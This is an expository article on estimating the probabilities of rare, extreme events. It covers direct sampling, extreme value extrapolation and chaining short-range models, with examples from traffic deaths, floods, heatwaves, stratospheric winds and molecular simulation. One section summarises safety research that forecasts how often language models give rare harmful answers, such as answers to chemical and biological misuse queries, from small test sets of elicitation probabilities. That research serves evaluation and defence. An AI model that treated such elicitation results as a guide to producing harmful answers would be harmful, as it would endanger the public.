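# Predicting rare, extreme behaviour from local learned models

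## Rare events, local models and three ways to estimate a small probability

Rare-event prediction is the part of statistics and simulation that deals with events that almost never happen, such as a bridge failing in an earthquake, a flood higher than any on record, or a fatal mistake by a machine that works well every day. Researchers usually have plenty of information about a system's ordinary behaviour and almost none about the event itself. Much of their work is therefore about whether they can reliably estimate a system's rarest and worst behaviour from how it behaves over short times, in single parts or in ordinary conditions. Computer models that learn from data have made this question more pressing, because they often predict ordinary behaviour very well.

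Suppose a company can show that its self-driving car handles each second of driving well, and wants to know the chance that the car kills someone in the next 100 million miles, the distance used as the unit in road-safety statistics. In the United States, 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to an estimate in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. The rate was 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 100 million miles takes about 12 billion seconds, so a car that matches the 2025 average accounts for one death roughly every 11 billion seconds. A million seconds of perfect driving is a reasonable test of how well the car drives, but it gives almost no information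 about its death rate.

### Rare is not the same as extreme

A rare event is an event with a very low probability, always measured per unit, such as a trial, a mile, a year or a query. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, set the threshold at about one in a thousand, which is only a convention. The unit matters as much as the number. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a language model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to each. The company running the model should expect about one harmful answer a day on average, even though most users will never see one.

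In an extreme event, a measured quantity such as wind speed, river level or a portfolio's daily loss takes a very large or very small value. Most extreme events are also rare, and writers often use the two words interchangeably. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016), for example, uses both for an observation that passes a high threshold. *Extreme events in dynamical systems and random walkers* (Nag Chowdhury, Ray and colleagues, 2021), which found no strict definition of an extreme event in the literature, points out that an extra finger at birth and a birthday on a leap day are rare but not extreme, while epileptic seizures are extreme events in the brain that occur frequently. *A statistical physics and dynamical systems perspective on geophysical extreme events* (2023) explains that two bodies of theory lie behind the two words. One studies the largest values in a long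 series of measurements, and the other studies states to which a system returns only after a very long time.

A fatal crash is rare, but it counts as extreme only if we can find a measurable quantity, such as the smallest gap between two cars, whose extreme values are crashes. One of the main methods for estimating small probabilities requires such a quantity.

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that holds the extreme values. A return period describes how far into the tail an event lies. It is the average time between events of at least a given severity, or one divided by their yearly rate. In *Revealing the statistics of extreme events hidden in short weather forecast data*, Finkel, Gerber and colleagues (2023) studied the sudden breakdown of the winds that circle the Arctic in winter, high in the stratosphere. The standard definition of a breakdown is a reversal of wind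 direction, which happens about 0.6 times a year and so has a return period of a little under two years. As they raised the required speed of the reversed wind to 52 metres a second, the return period grew to centuries.

### What makes a model local

A local model is valid for one short time step, for one component, or for the range of conditions in its data. Many models are local in all three senses, but each sense causes a different difficulty.

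A model can be local in time, such as a driving model that predicts where a cyclist will be one second from now. A crash usually takes longer than that to develop, so predicting one requires chaining many steps, with each step's output used as the next step's input. Errors that are harmless over a second may cancel out or build up over a minute, and we can't tell which from the accuracy of the one-second predictions.

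Models of single parts do not show whether the parts fail independently, which can greatly affect how often they fail together. Suppose a camera and the brakes each fail in one journey out of a thousand. If the failures are independent, both happen together in one journey out of a million. But if heavy rain causes half of each part's failures, and always causes both at once, they happen together in about one journey out of two thousand. That is five hundred times as often, although each part's failure rate is the same. Engineers call a shared source of failure, such as the rain here, a common cause.

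A model that learns from recorded data is also local to the conditions in the record. Coverage is the share of possible situations that the data includes, and rare situations, almost by definition, have little or no coverage. The model will still produce an answer for a situation unlike anything in its training data, but the data contained no examples that could correct that answer.

### Three routes to a small probability

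The most obvious way to estimate a small probability is direct sampling, which means running or watching the system and counting how often the event occurs. Extrapolation fits a mathematical curve to the largest values observed so far and uses it to estimate how often larger ones should occur. Composition computes the probability of a large or long event from local models of its steps or parts. For the car, direct sampling would mean counting deaths over an enormous distance, extrapolation would mean estimating the rate of collisions from near misses, and composition would mean calculating the fatality rate from models of what happens second by second.

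Direct sampling needs no theory of how the event comes about. Its accuracy does not depend on how many variables the system has or how irregular the set of dangerous situations is, which Beck and Zuev consider its main strength. But it does need occurrences of the event, and a short calculation shows how many.

Take N independent trials of an event with probability p. Score each trial 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The average score is the estimate of p. A single score has variance p(1 − p), so the average of N scores has variance p(1 − p)/N, and its standard deviation, the typical size of the error, is the square root of that. Dividing by p turns this into a relative error, the error as a fraction of the true value:

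relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np) when p is small.

Solving for N gives N = 1/(p × δ²), where δ is the relative error the analyst will tolerate. For an event with a probability of one in a million and a tolerance of 10%, N = 1/(10⁻⁶ × 10⁻²) = 10⁸, or 100 million samples.

The product Np is the expected number of occurrences. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about a hundred occurrences, whatever the event, and rarer events just take longer to produce them. Stricter accuracy requirements need more occurrences. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025) calculates that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability to within 5% of the truth, 95% of the time, takes 1.54 × 10¹² samples, or about 1,540 occurrences.

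Counting works when events are plentiful. The 2025 estimate for American roads rests on 36,640 deaths, which gives a sampling error of about half a per cent by the formula. Those deaths occurred over more than three trillion miles of driving. At the same rate, a hundred deaths would take about nine billion miles, a distance that any one new kind of car would struggle to reach.

The estimate becomes erratic when there are fewer occurrences. Finkel and colleagues illustrate this with a hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred, which is the same problem as looking for a once-a-century event in a hundred years of records. The probability of no heads is 0.366, of exactly one 0.370, and of two 0.185. An estimate from such a record is therefore more likely than not to be either zero or at least twice the true probability. With Np = 1, the formula gives a relative error of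 about 100%.

For a car or a climate, analysts can try simulating rare events instead of waiting for them, but Finkel and colleagues describe a limit to this approach for weather. A coarse model needs so little compute that it can simulate thousands of years, which gives precise statistics of a slightly wrong atmosphere. With an accurate model, each simulated year takes so much compute that runs are short and again contain too few rare events to estimate their probability reliably.

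### What the other two routes assume

*Quantifying the effect of interannual ocean variability* (2016), a study of how much human influence has changed the odds of extreme weather, compares counting with extrapolation. Counting makes no assumption about the distribution of temperature or rainfall, but it is "essentially useless" for an event that is extremely rare or has never occurred in the record. Extrapolation can estimate the probability of such events, but it requires extra assumptions. For example, the standard theory assumes that observations are independent of one another, which is untrue in many practical cases, according to *Extreme Events* (2018).

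Even so, extrapolation can do surprisingly well. Carney, Kantz and Nicol (2020), in *Analysis and Simulation of Extremes and Rare Events in Complex Systems*, compared direct sampling, extrapolation and two versions of importance sampling, which makes the event more common in simulation and then corrects the estimate to account for this. They gave each method the same amount of computation and checked its estimates against those from a very long control run. They tested the methods on a simple random process, a much simplified model of chaotic dynamics called Lorenz '96, and a climate model. Extrapolation performed best. They think this is probably because it requires estimating only three numbers, since the theory supplies the shape of the curve. However, the tests suited extrapolation because the rare event in every system was a high value of a single measured quantity. To use it in the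 same way for fatal crashes, someone would first have to find a quantity whose extreme values correspond to a crash.

Composition estimates a small probability by joining local models, so both the models and the way of joining them must be right. Finkel and colleagues used it to study breakdowns of the polar winds, which could happen at any time in a 120-day season. Their weather forecasts, started from 20 past winters, were only 46 days long, so no single forecast could give the probability for a whole season. But ten forecasts were started twice a week, and together they held about 900 years' worth of winter days. By combining the chance of a breakdown on each day across all the forecasts running that day, Finkel and colleagues estimated the severity of once-in-500-year events. For moderately rare breakdowns, the estimates agreed with the historical record and had much narrower error bars.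 The record is too short to check the estimates for rarer events. The 900 years also contain less independent information than the figure suggests, because forecasts that start on the same day from almost the same weather take several days to diverge.

### Good on average, wrong in the tail

All three routes need an estimate whose error is small relative to p, which is a much stricter requirement than it may appear. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives a simple example. When p is tiny, direct sampling will most likely return zero, which is very close to p in absolute terms but has a relative error of 100%.

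The same problem arises with the car, where more is at stake. Suppose the true probability of a fatal error is one in ten billion per second, and a learned model of the car estimates it at one in a billion. The difference is less than a billionth, too small for any ordinary accuracy score to detect. Yet over the 12 billion seconds it takes to drive a hundred million miles, the model predicts 12 deaths, while the true expected number is 1.2.

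Forecasters met this problem long before machine learning. In the United States in 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page on forecast verification, gives counts for 2,803 forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Tornadoes occurred in 51 cases. Finley predicted 28 of these, missed 23, and gave 72 false alarms. A critic noted that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time, a higher score than Finley's even though it would have missed every tornado.

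Machine learning builds in this kind of score, because training adjusts a model to minimize its average error. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that such training can fail to control the probability of harmful tail events. Wu and Hilton (2024) formulated this concern as a research problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model and a precise description of its inputs, the task is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling.

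Training a model to minimise squared error, a common objective, can make it miss extremes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 40 °C with probability one in ten and 30 °C otherwise. The single prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, 31 °C. A model that always predicts the mean therefore does best on its training objective but never predicts 40 °C.

A model can score almost perfectly on its whole predicted distribution and still get the tail wrong. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved this for every proper scoring rule, meaning every score whose expected value is best when the forecast matches the true distribution. Suppose the forecast mixes the true distribution G with a small share λ of another distribution F that has a much heavier tail. The expected score worsens by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a fixed constant,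 so the penalty vanishes as λ shrinks. Yet the far tail of the mixture follows F for every λ above zero. For example, let G be the standard bell curve, let F exceed any value x above 1 with probability 1/x², and let λ be one in a million. The probability of a value above 10 is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ under G and about 10⁻⁸ under the mixture, which is fifteen orders of magnitude larger, although the expected score hardly changes.

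Learned models are not necessarily bad at predicting extremes, and for weather the evidence is divided. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes one comparison that found AI models worse than a physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind, and another that found them marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the poor performance reported for AI models to unfair comparisons. Earlier studies mostly compared AI models that output a mean with a single run of a physics-based model, which is not pulled towards the mean.

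Wessel and colleagues compared two AI models that each produce many possible forecasts with the European weather centre's set of physics-based forecasts, for heat over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of the heat records that occurred were hotter than every physics-based forecast, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the two AI models. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, similar to the AI models' figures, but the AI models still did better on scores that also reward well-judged probabilities.

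This is good evidence that a learned model can handle part of the tail, though it covers one year and one kind of extreme. A "record" here means any value above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same grid cell, month and hour of the day. Such records are rare in any one place but common across all the world's land in a year, so Wessel and colleagues had enough to count.

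## Extrapolating from the extremes already seen

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind extrapolation, doesn't require a model of what causes a flood or a heatwave. It works because the largest values of very different quantities follow one small family of curves, much as their averages follow the bell curve.

### Two limit theorems

The older method uses block maxima. Divide a long series of measurements into blocks of equal length, such as years, and keep only the largest value in each. Suppose the measurements are independent and all come from the same distribution. If the block maximum, after shifting and rescaling, approaches a limiting distribution as the blocks get longer, that limit must be a generalised extreme value distribution, or GEV (leaving aside the trivial case of a single fixed value):

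G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

G(x) is the probability that a block's maximum is at most x. The formula applies wherever the square bracket is positive. The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, and the scale σ sets how widely they spread.

The shape parameter ξ matters most for rare events because it controls how fast the tail thins out. If ξ is negative, the quantity has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)), which has an exponential tail, so each further metre or degree divides the probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law. Far enough out, each doubling of the value then divides the probability by the same factor, so enormous values remain fairly likely.

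Keeping one value per year wastes data, since a single year may bring three great floods. The second method keeps every value above a high threshold u. Under the same conditions, the amount y by which a value exceeds the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Carney and colleagues note that the two methods are mathematically equivalent. If the maximum of m measurements follows G, a single measurement exceeds a high value x with probability about [1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)/m. Dividing this probability at x = u + y by its value at x = u gives the Pareto formula, with the same ξ and with β = σ + ξ(u − μ).

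### From a fitted curve to a 1,000-year flood

Take an invented river with 50 years of records. Its floods rise above 5 metres twice a year on average, so the analyst has 100 exceedances to fit, and the fitted scale β is 0.5 metres. Write λ for the yearly number of exceedances. The level that the river passes on average once in T years is then

x = u + (β/ξ)[(λT)^ξ − 1], or u + β ln(λT) when ξ = 0.

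With ξ = 0, the 1,000-year level is 5 + 0.5 × ln(2,000) = 8.8 metres. Other values of ξ give very different answers:

| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6.1 m | 7.0 m |
| −0.1 | 6.3 m | 7.7 m |
| 0 | 6.5 m | 8.8 m |
| 0.1 | 6.7 m | 10.7 m |
| 0.2 | 7.1 m | 13.9 m |

The five curves differ by less than a metre at the 10-year level, which the record can check, and by about seven metres at the 1,000-year level, which it can't. Nor does the record pin down ξ. The standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances, or roughly 0.1 here, so neighbouring rows of the table are one standard error apart. A flood of 10.7 metres comes once in 1,000 years if ξ is 0.1 and once in about 44,000 years if ξ is 0. (Refitting would also change β a little, which offsets part of the difference.)

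### What the extrapolation takes for granted

The error bars reflect uncertainty about ξ but not the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong, and the example relied on several of them.

One assumption is stationarity, meaning that the distribution stays the same over time. A warming climate violates this assumption, although analysts can partly correct for this by letting the location μ change with global temperature. Measurements need not be fully independent. Carney and colleagues describe conditions under which dependent measurements still lead to the same limit, essentially that correlations fade quickly enough and that large values do not recur too soon after one another. Mathematicians have proved that many chaotic systems obey extreme value laws.

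The theorems describe the limit of infinitely long blocks or ever higher thresholds, so the data must also be close enough to that limit. Convergence can be slow even when the measurements are independent. Raising the threshold brings the data closer to the limit but leaves fewer points to fit.

The hardest premise to check is that moderate and extreme events share one mechanism. If snowmelt causes a river's ordinary floods but a dam burst would cause its worst one, a century of snowmelt flood records contains no information about the dam, even if the model fits those records very well.

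### The heatwave above the upper limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke temperature records by several degrees. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied daily maximum temperatures averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The hottest day of 2021 reached 39.7 °C, compared with a previous record of 34.0 °C.

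They fitted a GEV distribution to the yearly maxima up to 2020, with a location parameter that shifted in proportion to global temperature. It described those years very well. Its shape parameter was about −0.4, which implies an upper limit, estimated at 35.5 ± 1.3 °C. The actual temperature was more than 4 °C above that limit, so an analyst using this curve in 2020 would have given such a day a probability of zero.

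Philip and colleagues then tried two other fits. One used the same data but rejected every curve whose upper limit lay below the 2021 value of 39.7 °C. This moved the shape parameter to about −0.2, fitted the earlier years noticeably worse, and gave a return period of at least 10,000 years. The other added the 2021 value to the data and gave 1,000 years, with a 95% confidence interval that starts at 100 years and has no upper limit. They adopted this last estimate but acknowledged that none of the three fits was fully satisfying. The original fit had made the heatwave impossible, so the result depended heavily on how they treated one data point.

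They mainly wanted to measure the effect of climate change, and the exact return period matters less for that. They concluded that the heatwave would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming. But a city deciding how hot a day its hospitals must withstand needs to know how often such heat occurs.

One of the premises may have failed, or the region may just have been very unlucky. Philip and colleagues assumed bad luck and made a rough check. The heat covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so a similar heatwave could have happened in some 60 areas, and one of them should see a 1,000-year heatwave about every 15 years. This is a good reason not to read too much into one extreme case. However, the 1,000-year figure comes from the fit that already includes the heatwave. The calculation can't justify the original fit, which gave a heatwave like this zero probability, because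 the chance remains zero across all 60 areas.

The alternative is that some process amplified the heat and put it in a different population from earlier heatwaves. The evidence for this is mixed. Philip and colleagues found that the air circulation pattern was probably not exceptional, although the temperatures were. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) points to a mechanism not seen in known cases. Several days earlier, clouds and rain in an atmospheric river, a long band of very moist air, had released heat over the Pacific and warmed the air that later settled over the region. According to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), however, past heatwaves had similar ingredients, and 2021 differed because several of these ingredients were exceptionally large, including record temperatures in the middle of the atmosphere.

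I don't think this disagreement would have helped anyone in 2020.

 The curve matched the years up to 2020 very well, so the fit itself gave no reason to distrust it, whichever explanation is right.

### A comparison in which the premises held

Carney and colleagues found that extrapolation beat direct sampling and two rare-event algorithms given the same amount of computing, but their three systems, unlike the heatwave, met the assumptions of extrapolation almost by design. The random process keeps drifting back towards zero, and Lorenz '96 is a ring of 32 interacting variables whose equations never change. The researchers ran the climate model in permanent July conditions, without seasons or a warming trend, and looked for high European temperatures averaged over eight days. They also spaced their samples far enough apart to be nearly independent.

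The check was also weaker for the climate model than for the first two systems. In those two, each method used between 0.3% and 10% of the computation of the control run that supplied the right answer. In the climate model, each method used 81,600 simulated days and the control run had only 144,000, so the control could not test estimates far beyond the reach of direct sampling. There the fitted curve agreed almost completely with direct sampling over most of the range, and had the advantage of extending further.

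Extrapolation was not always more accurate than the two algorithms. Both algorithms copy the simulation runs that are heading towards high values and delete others, and a parameter sets how strongly they favour the high values. For a single threshold with a well-chosen parameter, one of them, genealogical particle analysis, had a lower relative error than the fitted curve. In Lorenz '96, with 5,000 starting runs, it also seemed more accurate at the longest return times, though its estimates scattered much more widely. But the best parameter value differs from threshold to threshold, and in a complex system it is usually unknown in advance.

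Some of the tuning used information that a real forecaster would lack. For the comparison with genealogical particle analysis, Carney and colleagues tried blocks of 10 and 100 values and kept whichever matched the control run better. The algorithms also had an advantage, because the comparison of computing effort for the climate model left out trial runs with less successful parameters. The results support using a fitted curve for a single, stationary quantity when the analyst wants a whole range of return periods, but they don't apply to a case like the 2021 heatwave, where the premises are in doubt.

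### Forecasting a language model's worst answers

A harmful answer from a language model is a yes-or-no event, so it has no obvious size to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability varies continuously from query to query, and a query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a p of one in a million. They use the highest values of p in a small test set to predict the highest p among the many queries of a deployment.

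They first convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. They then assume that the score has an exponential tail. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, this means that

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. This score grows linearly with ln n, so −ln p shrinks as a power of n.

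Suppose −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in queries, and the worst of 100 queries has a p of two in a billion (−ln p = 20). A test of 100 queries would look safe, but the worst of 1,000 would have a p of about 0.005%, the worst of 10,000 about 0.7%, and the worst of 100,000 about 8%.

Jones and colleagues assume an exponential tail, so they fix the shape parameter at ξ = 0 instead of estimating it. That removes the largest source of scatter in the river example, but the forecast will be wrong if the true tail is heavier or lighter. They justify the assumption partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and partly by the fact that the forecasts worked.

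For the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each query, they computed the probability that a model would give one specific harmful answer. They used four models from Anthropic, the AI company where most of the researchers work. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest value of this probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

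The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, though 72% fell within one order of magnitude of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 fell within one order of magnitude.

These errors are large, but Jones and colleagues got larger ones from their baseline, a bell curve fitted to all the scores in the test set. This amounts to predicting the extremes from ordinary behaviour. The bell curve's average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten. The gap widened when they forecast how often queries would pass a fixed danger level that, judging by the test set, is very rarely passed. The line's error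 was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the bell curve's was between 3.3 and 4.

Some other tests gave much smaller errors. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from a model and counted how many contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But they drew at most 500 answers per query, too few to measure probabilities far below one in 500, and forecast to no more than 10,000 queries. The test therefore didn't include the very small probabilities that caused the largest errors.

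Deployed models answer billions of queries. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, about twice the longest range in the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to carry over, since this is only a little further along a logarithmic axis. The river table is a reason for caution, because a small error in the curve's shape matters more the further the curve extends.

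### When the test set lacks the dangerous kind of query

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts labelled "toxic". They defined risk as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they randomly split a set of prompts into 250 for fitting and 2,050 for checking. Although the checking set was only about eight times larger than the fitting set, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. Because the split was random, a change in the kind of prompt between test and deployment can't explain the error.

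Their analysis separates several sources of error. The top scores in a test set vary by chance, and with the usual way of fitting the line this tends to make forecasts too high, which fits Jones and colleagues' overestimating more often than they underestimated. The line runs too low if the true tail is heavier than exponential, or if a rare and dangerous kind of query is missing from the test set. If one query in 100,000 is of that kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million will contain about ten. The line then describes only the other queries. The one-mechanism premise can fail in this way even when the sampling method is random and perfectly representative.

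Angell and colleagues (2026) criticise Jones and colleagues for relying on hand-made stand-ins for risk, such as the probability of one particular sentence. They instead estimate the chance that a query gets any harmful answer, and report that extreme value theory can use these estimates to predict average and worst-case harm on new queries. They also found that innocent rewording of a query can change its risk by several orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts make a model consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and reports that the probabilities vary substantially with the distribution of prompts. A forecast made for one group of users may therefore not hold for another, or for the same users a year later. Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries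 to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that sees only the common inputs can succeed. They therefore propose changing the model. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large mock deployment, and adjust the model until the line through the test scores predicts the worst scores in the deployment. In a game where a language model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model less cut the error by a median factor of 3.3. The forecast could still fail if a dangerous kind of query is missing from the large set, because the training never sees it.

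## Chaining short-range predictions over time

Composition over time starts from the steps that lead up to an extreme event, whereas fitting a curve to past extremes leaves out how they came about. Where composition works, it needs far less data than counting how often the event occurs.

Suppose a serious crash requires six escalations in a row. A car ahead brakes hard, the car behind reacts late, its tyres lose grip, and so on. Each escalation follows the previous one with probability 0.1, and otherwise the situation returns to normal. An episode then ends in a crash with probability 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating this probability by direct sampling with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million episodes.

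The alternative is to estimate each link separately, with n trials that start just after the previous escalation. Each estimate has a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1n)), or 3/√n. When we multiply independent estimates, the squares of their relative errors add (as long as the errors are small), so the product has a relative error of √(6 × 9/n) = √(54/n). This falls to 10% at n = 5,400. The six links take 32,400 trials in total, about 3,000 times fewer than direct sampling, and each trial covers only one link of the episode.

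The advantage of chaining grows as the event gets rarer. With nine such links, the probability is one in a billion. Direct sampling takes 100 billion episodes, while the chain takes 8,100 trials per link, or 72,900 in all.

This method requires starting trials partway through a sequence of escalations. That is possible with a simulator, or with a large record that includes many moments just after, say, the third escalation. The trials must also start from the same mix of situations that the earlier escalations would have produced, which is much harder to arrange.

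### The committor

Few real events follow a fixed sequence of steps, so researchers use the committor, which works for any route. The committor q(x) is the probability that a system starting from state x reaches the rare event, B, before it reaches the ordinary states, A. For a car, A could be normal driving and B a crash. The committor is 0 in A and 1 in B. In the six-link chain, it is 0.01 after four escalations, because two more must follow.

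For every state in between, the committor obeys a simple rule:

q(x) = Σ P(x → y) q(y), summed over all possible next states y.

The probability of reaching B from today's state is the average of the probabilities from tomorrow's possible states, weighted by how likely each state is. This rule holds because the system must first move to some state y, and from there its chance of reaching B is q(y). It requires the next step to depend only on the present state (the Markov property).

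In the six-link chain, we can work backwards from the crash, where q = 1. One escalation earlier, q = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, then 0.01, and so on down to one in a million at the start. Most systems can also slip back partway and climb again. If each failed escalation drops the system by one rung instead of to the bottom, the value on rung three depends on those on rungs two and four, so we must solve the equations for all the rungs together. From the first rung, the chance of reaching the sixth before falling back to the start is 1.5 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 if every failure returns the system to the start.

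The committor can also be found by direct sampling. *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data* (Weare and Dinner, 2026), a review of such methods in chemistry, describes launching many simulations from one state and counting how many reach B first. Every simulation has to run until it reaches A or B, and together they give the committor for only that starting state. The recursion needs just a short run from each state, and solving it gives the committor for all of them at once.

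### Building the chain from short runs

A Markov state model applies the recursion. Researchers divide the possible states into bins, then count, across many short runs, how often a run that starts in bin i is in bin j after a fixed time, called the lag. The counts give a table of transition probabilities, and solving the committor equations with this table gives a committor value for each bin. No single run has to reach the event, or even cover much of the path to it.

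Weare and Dinner identify two errors that remain even with unlimited data. One comes from giving every state in a bin the same committor, although some may be much closer to the event than others. Smaller bins reduce this error but leave fewer runs in each.

The other error comes from the lag. A run may enter B and leave again before the lag is over, so a count based only on the end point misses the event. Stopping each run as soon as it enters A or B fixes this. Researchers compared estimates with and without stopping for the folding of villin, a small protein, using neural networks in place of bins. Without stopping, the estimated folding rate kept falling as they lengthened the lag, but with stopping it levelled off near the rate they had counted directly in long simulations.

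Chemists need such methods because detailed simulations of molecules rarely cover more than a ten-thousandth of a second, while many important changes take far longer. Weare and Dinner describe a study of how two joined insulin molecules separate. The researchers ran simulations of 5 billionths of a second each, 94 millionths of a second in total, and estimated that a separation happens about once every tenth of a second, roughly a thousand times longer than all their simulations combined. Weare and Dinner compare this estimate only with older theories of reaction rates, which gave markedly faster separation, and no long simulation exists to show which is right.

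In easier systems, researchers can check these predictions against long simulations. For a small helix that flips between left-handed and right-handed forms, a neural network trained on 6,910 short runs closely reproduced the committors that researchers had counted from 20 long runs. The short runs totalled about 138 microseconds of simulated time and the long runs 100 microseconds, so this test supports the method's accuracy but does not show that it needs less simulation.

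### Centuries of winters from 46-day forecasts

Finkel and colleagues' study of polar winds demonstrates chaining with a realistic model of the atmosphere. They used 46-day forecasts to estimate, in two ways, the probability of a breakdown at any time between 1 November and 28 February.

The simpler method, flux counting, adds up the daily chances of a breakdown. It counts only the first time in a winter that the wind falls below the chosen threshold, so no winter counts twice. For the part of the winter before a forecast began, Finkel and colleagues used the actual weather.

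The other method was a Markov state model. Finkel and colleagues described the atmosphere on each day by one wind speed on that day and the four days before, and grouped these descriptions into 150 bins. They then counted transitions from each day's bins to the next day's. At the end of February the committor is 0 for every bin in which the wind is still above the threshold, because the season is over. They worked backwards from there, one day at a time, to 1 November, and averaged the committors over the states in which a winter can begin.

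To choose the number of bins and past days, they scored each version on how well it predicted breakdowns within 20 days, which they could check directly against the forecasts. A version with 15 days of wind and 200 bins scored slightly better than the one they used. They rejected it because, when they recalculated its rates from random halves of the 20 winters, the results shifted systematically away from the full estimate, a sign of overfitting.

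The two methods gave very similar rates. Flux counting uses no bins and doesn't assume that the next day depends only on the present description, so this agreement suggests that the Markov state model's simplifications introduced little error. However, both methods use the same forecasts, so the agreement is not evidence that the forecasts are right.

To test that, Finkel and colleagues compared the rates with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations. For events with return periods of two to three years, the estimates agreed with both the 20 winters of 1996–2015, from which the forecasts started, and the full 61 winters of 1959–2019. For stronger breakdowns, with winds reversed to about 28 metres a second, the estimates were closer to the 61-year record, in which breakdowns were slightly less frequent. Finkel and colleagues infer that the extra breakdowns in the shorter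 period were mostly due to chance, though they acknowledge that the forecast model could have missed a real change.

A reversal to 40 metres a second is estimated to happen only once or twice in a thousand years. This is too far into the tail to check against the record, so the reason to believe it is that the estimates agree with the record for milder events.

Finkel and colleagues name three possible sources of error in the comparison with the reanalysis. The forecast model may be wrong, the climate may have changed over the years of the record, and the calculation has numerical errors from the limited number of forecasts and from the bins. A single comparison can't separate the three, and errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Strictly, the estimates describe the winters that the 2017 version of the European weather centre's model would produce under the conditions of 1996–2015.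 The centre designed the model for short forecasts, and it might drift into unrealistic weather if it ran for centuries. Using short forecasts reduces that risk because each one starts from weather close to what really occurred.

The same feature limits how far the method can reach. Every forecast begins near the real weather of one of 20 winters and has 46 days to move away from it. The Markov state model can join forecasts only through states that at least one forecast has visited. More winters or longer forecasts would extend the method's reach. So would starting new forecasts from the most extreme states reached so far, as splitting algorithms do. According to *Approximating committor functions* (2026), the committor would be the ideal guide for these algorithms. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2025) used methods of this family to estimate a 150-year return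 period from 20 years of simulation in a simplified atmosphere.

### Why so little data can be enough

The six-link chain shows how composition can save data, but its links are independent and its path is fixed. The saving might be lost when thousands of estimated transitions feed into one another. According to standard theory for systems of linear equations, small errors in the transition table can, in the worst case, grow by a factor comparable to the average waiting time divided by the lag. For a rare event, that factor would cancel most of the benefit of short runs.

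In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) proved that this worst case is far too pessimistic for many systems. Temporal-difference learning, a method from reinforcement learning (machine learning from rewards), estimates long-run outcomes by making the estimate for each state agree with the estimates for the states that follow. The version Cheng and Weare analyse has a finite number of states and amounts to a Markov state model with stopped runs.

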